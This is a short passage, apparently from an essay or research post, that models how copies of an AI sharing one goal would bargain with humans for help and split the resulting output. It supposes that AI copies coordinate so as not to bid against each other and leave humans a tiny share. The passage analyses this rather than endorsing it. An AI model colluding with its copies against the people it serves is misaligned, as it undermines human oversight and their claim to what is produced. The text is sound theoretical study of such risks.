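A common goal among the copies could be good or bad for humans. Suppose that two AIs compete for human help, which would add 0.5 units to the output of either, and that people will help only if they receive at least 0.4. Two selfish AIs would raise their offers towards 0.5. Two copies with a common goal would not care which of them got the help, so neither would offer more than 0.4. If each copy favoured itself even slightly, they would bid against each other again unless they agreed not to compete.

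In a tug-of-war, people would do better if the AIs shared a common goal. The AIs would then not waste effort competing with each other, so people would in effect face a single AI. In the earlier example, people would get 1% of what was left instead of about 0.01%.

An AI's concern for its copies could also reduce the share it leaves to humans. For example, an AI with logarithmic payoffs and a thousand copies might give humans a weight of 0.01. Humans would get about 1% if it treated all the copies as one party, but about 0.001% if it gave each copy a full claim of its own.
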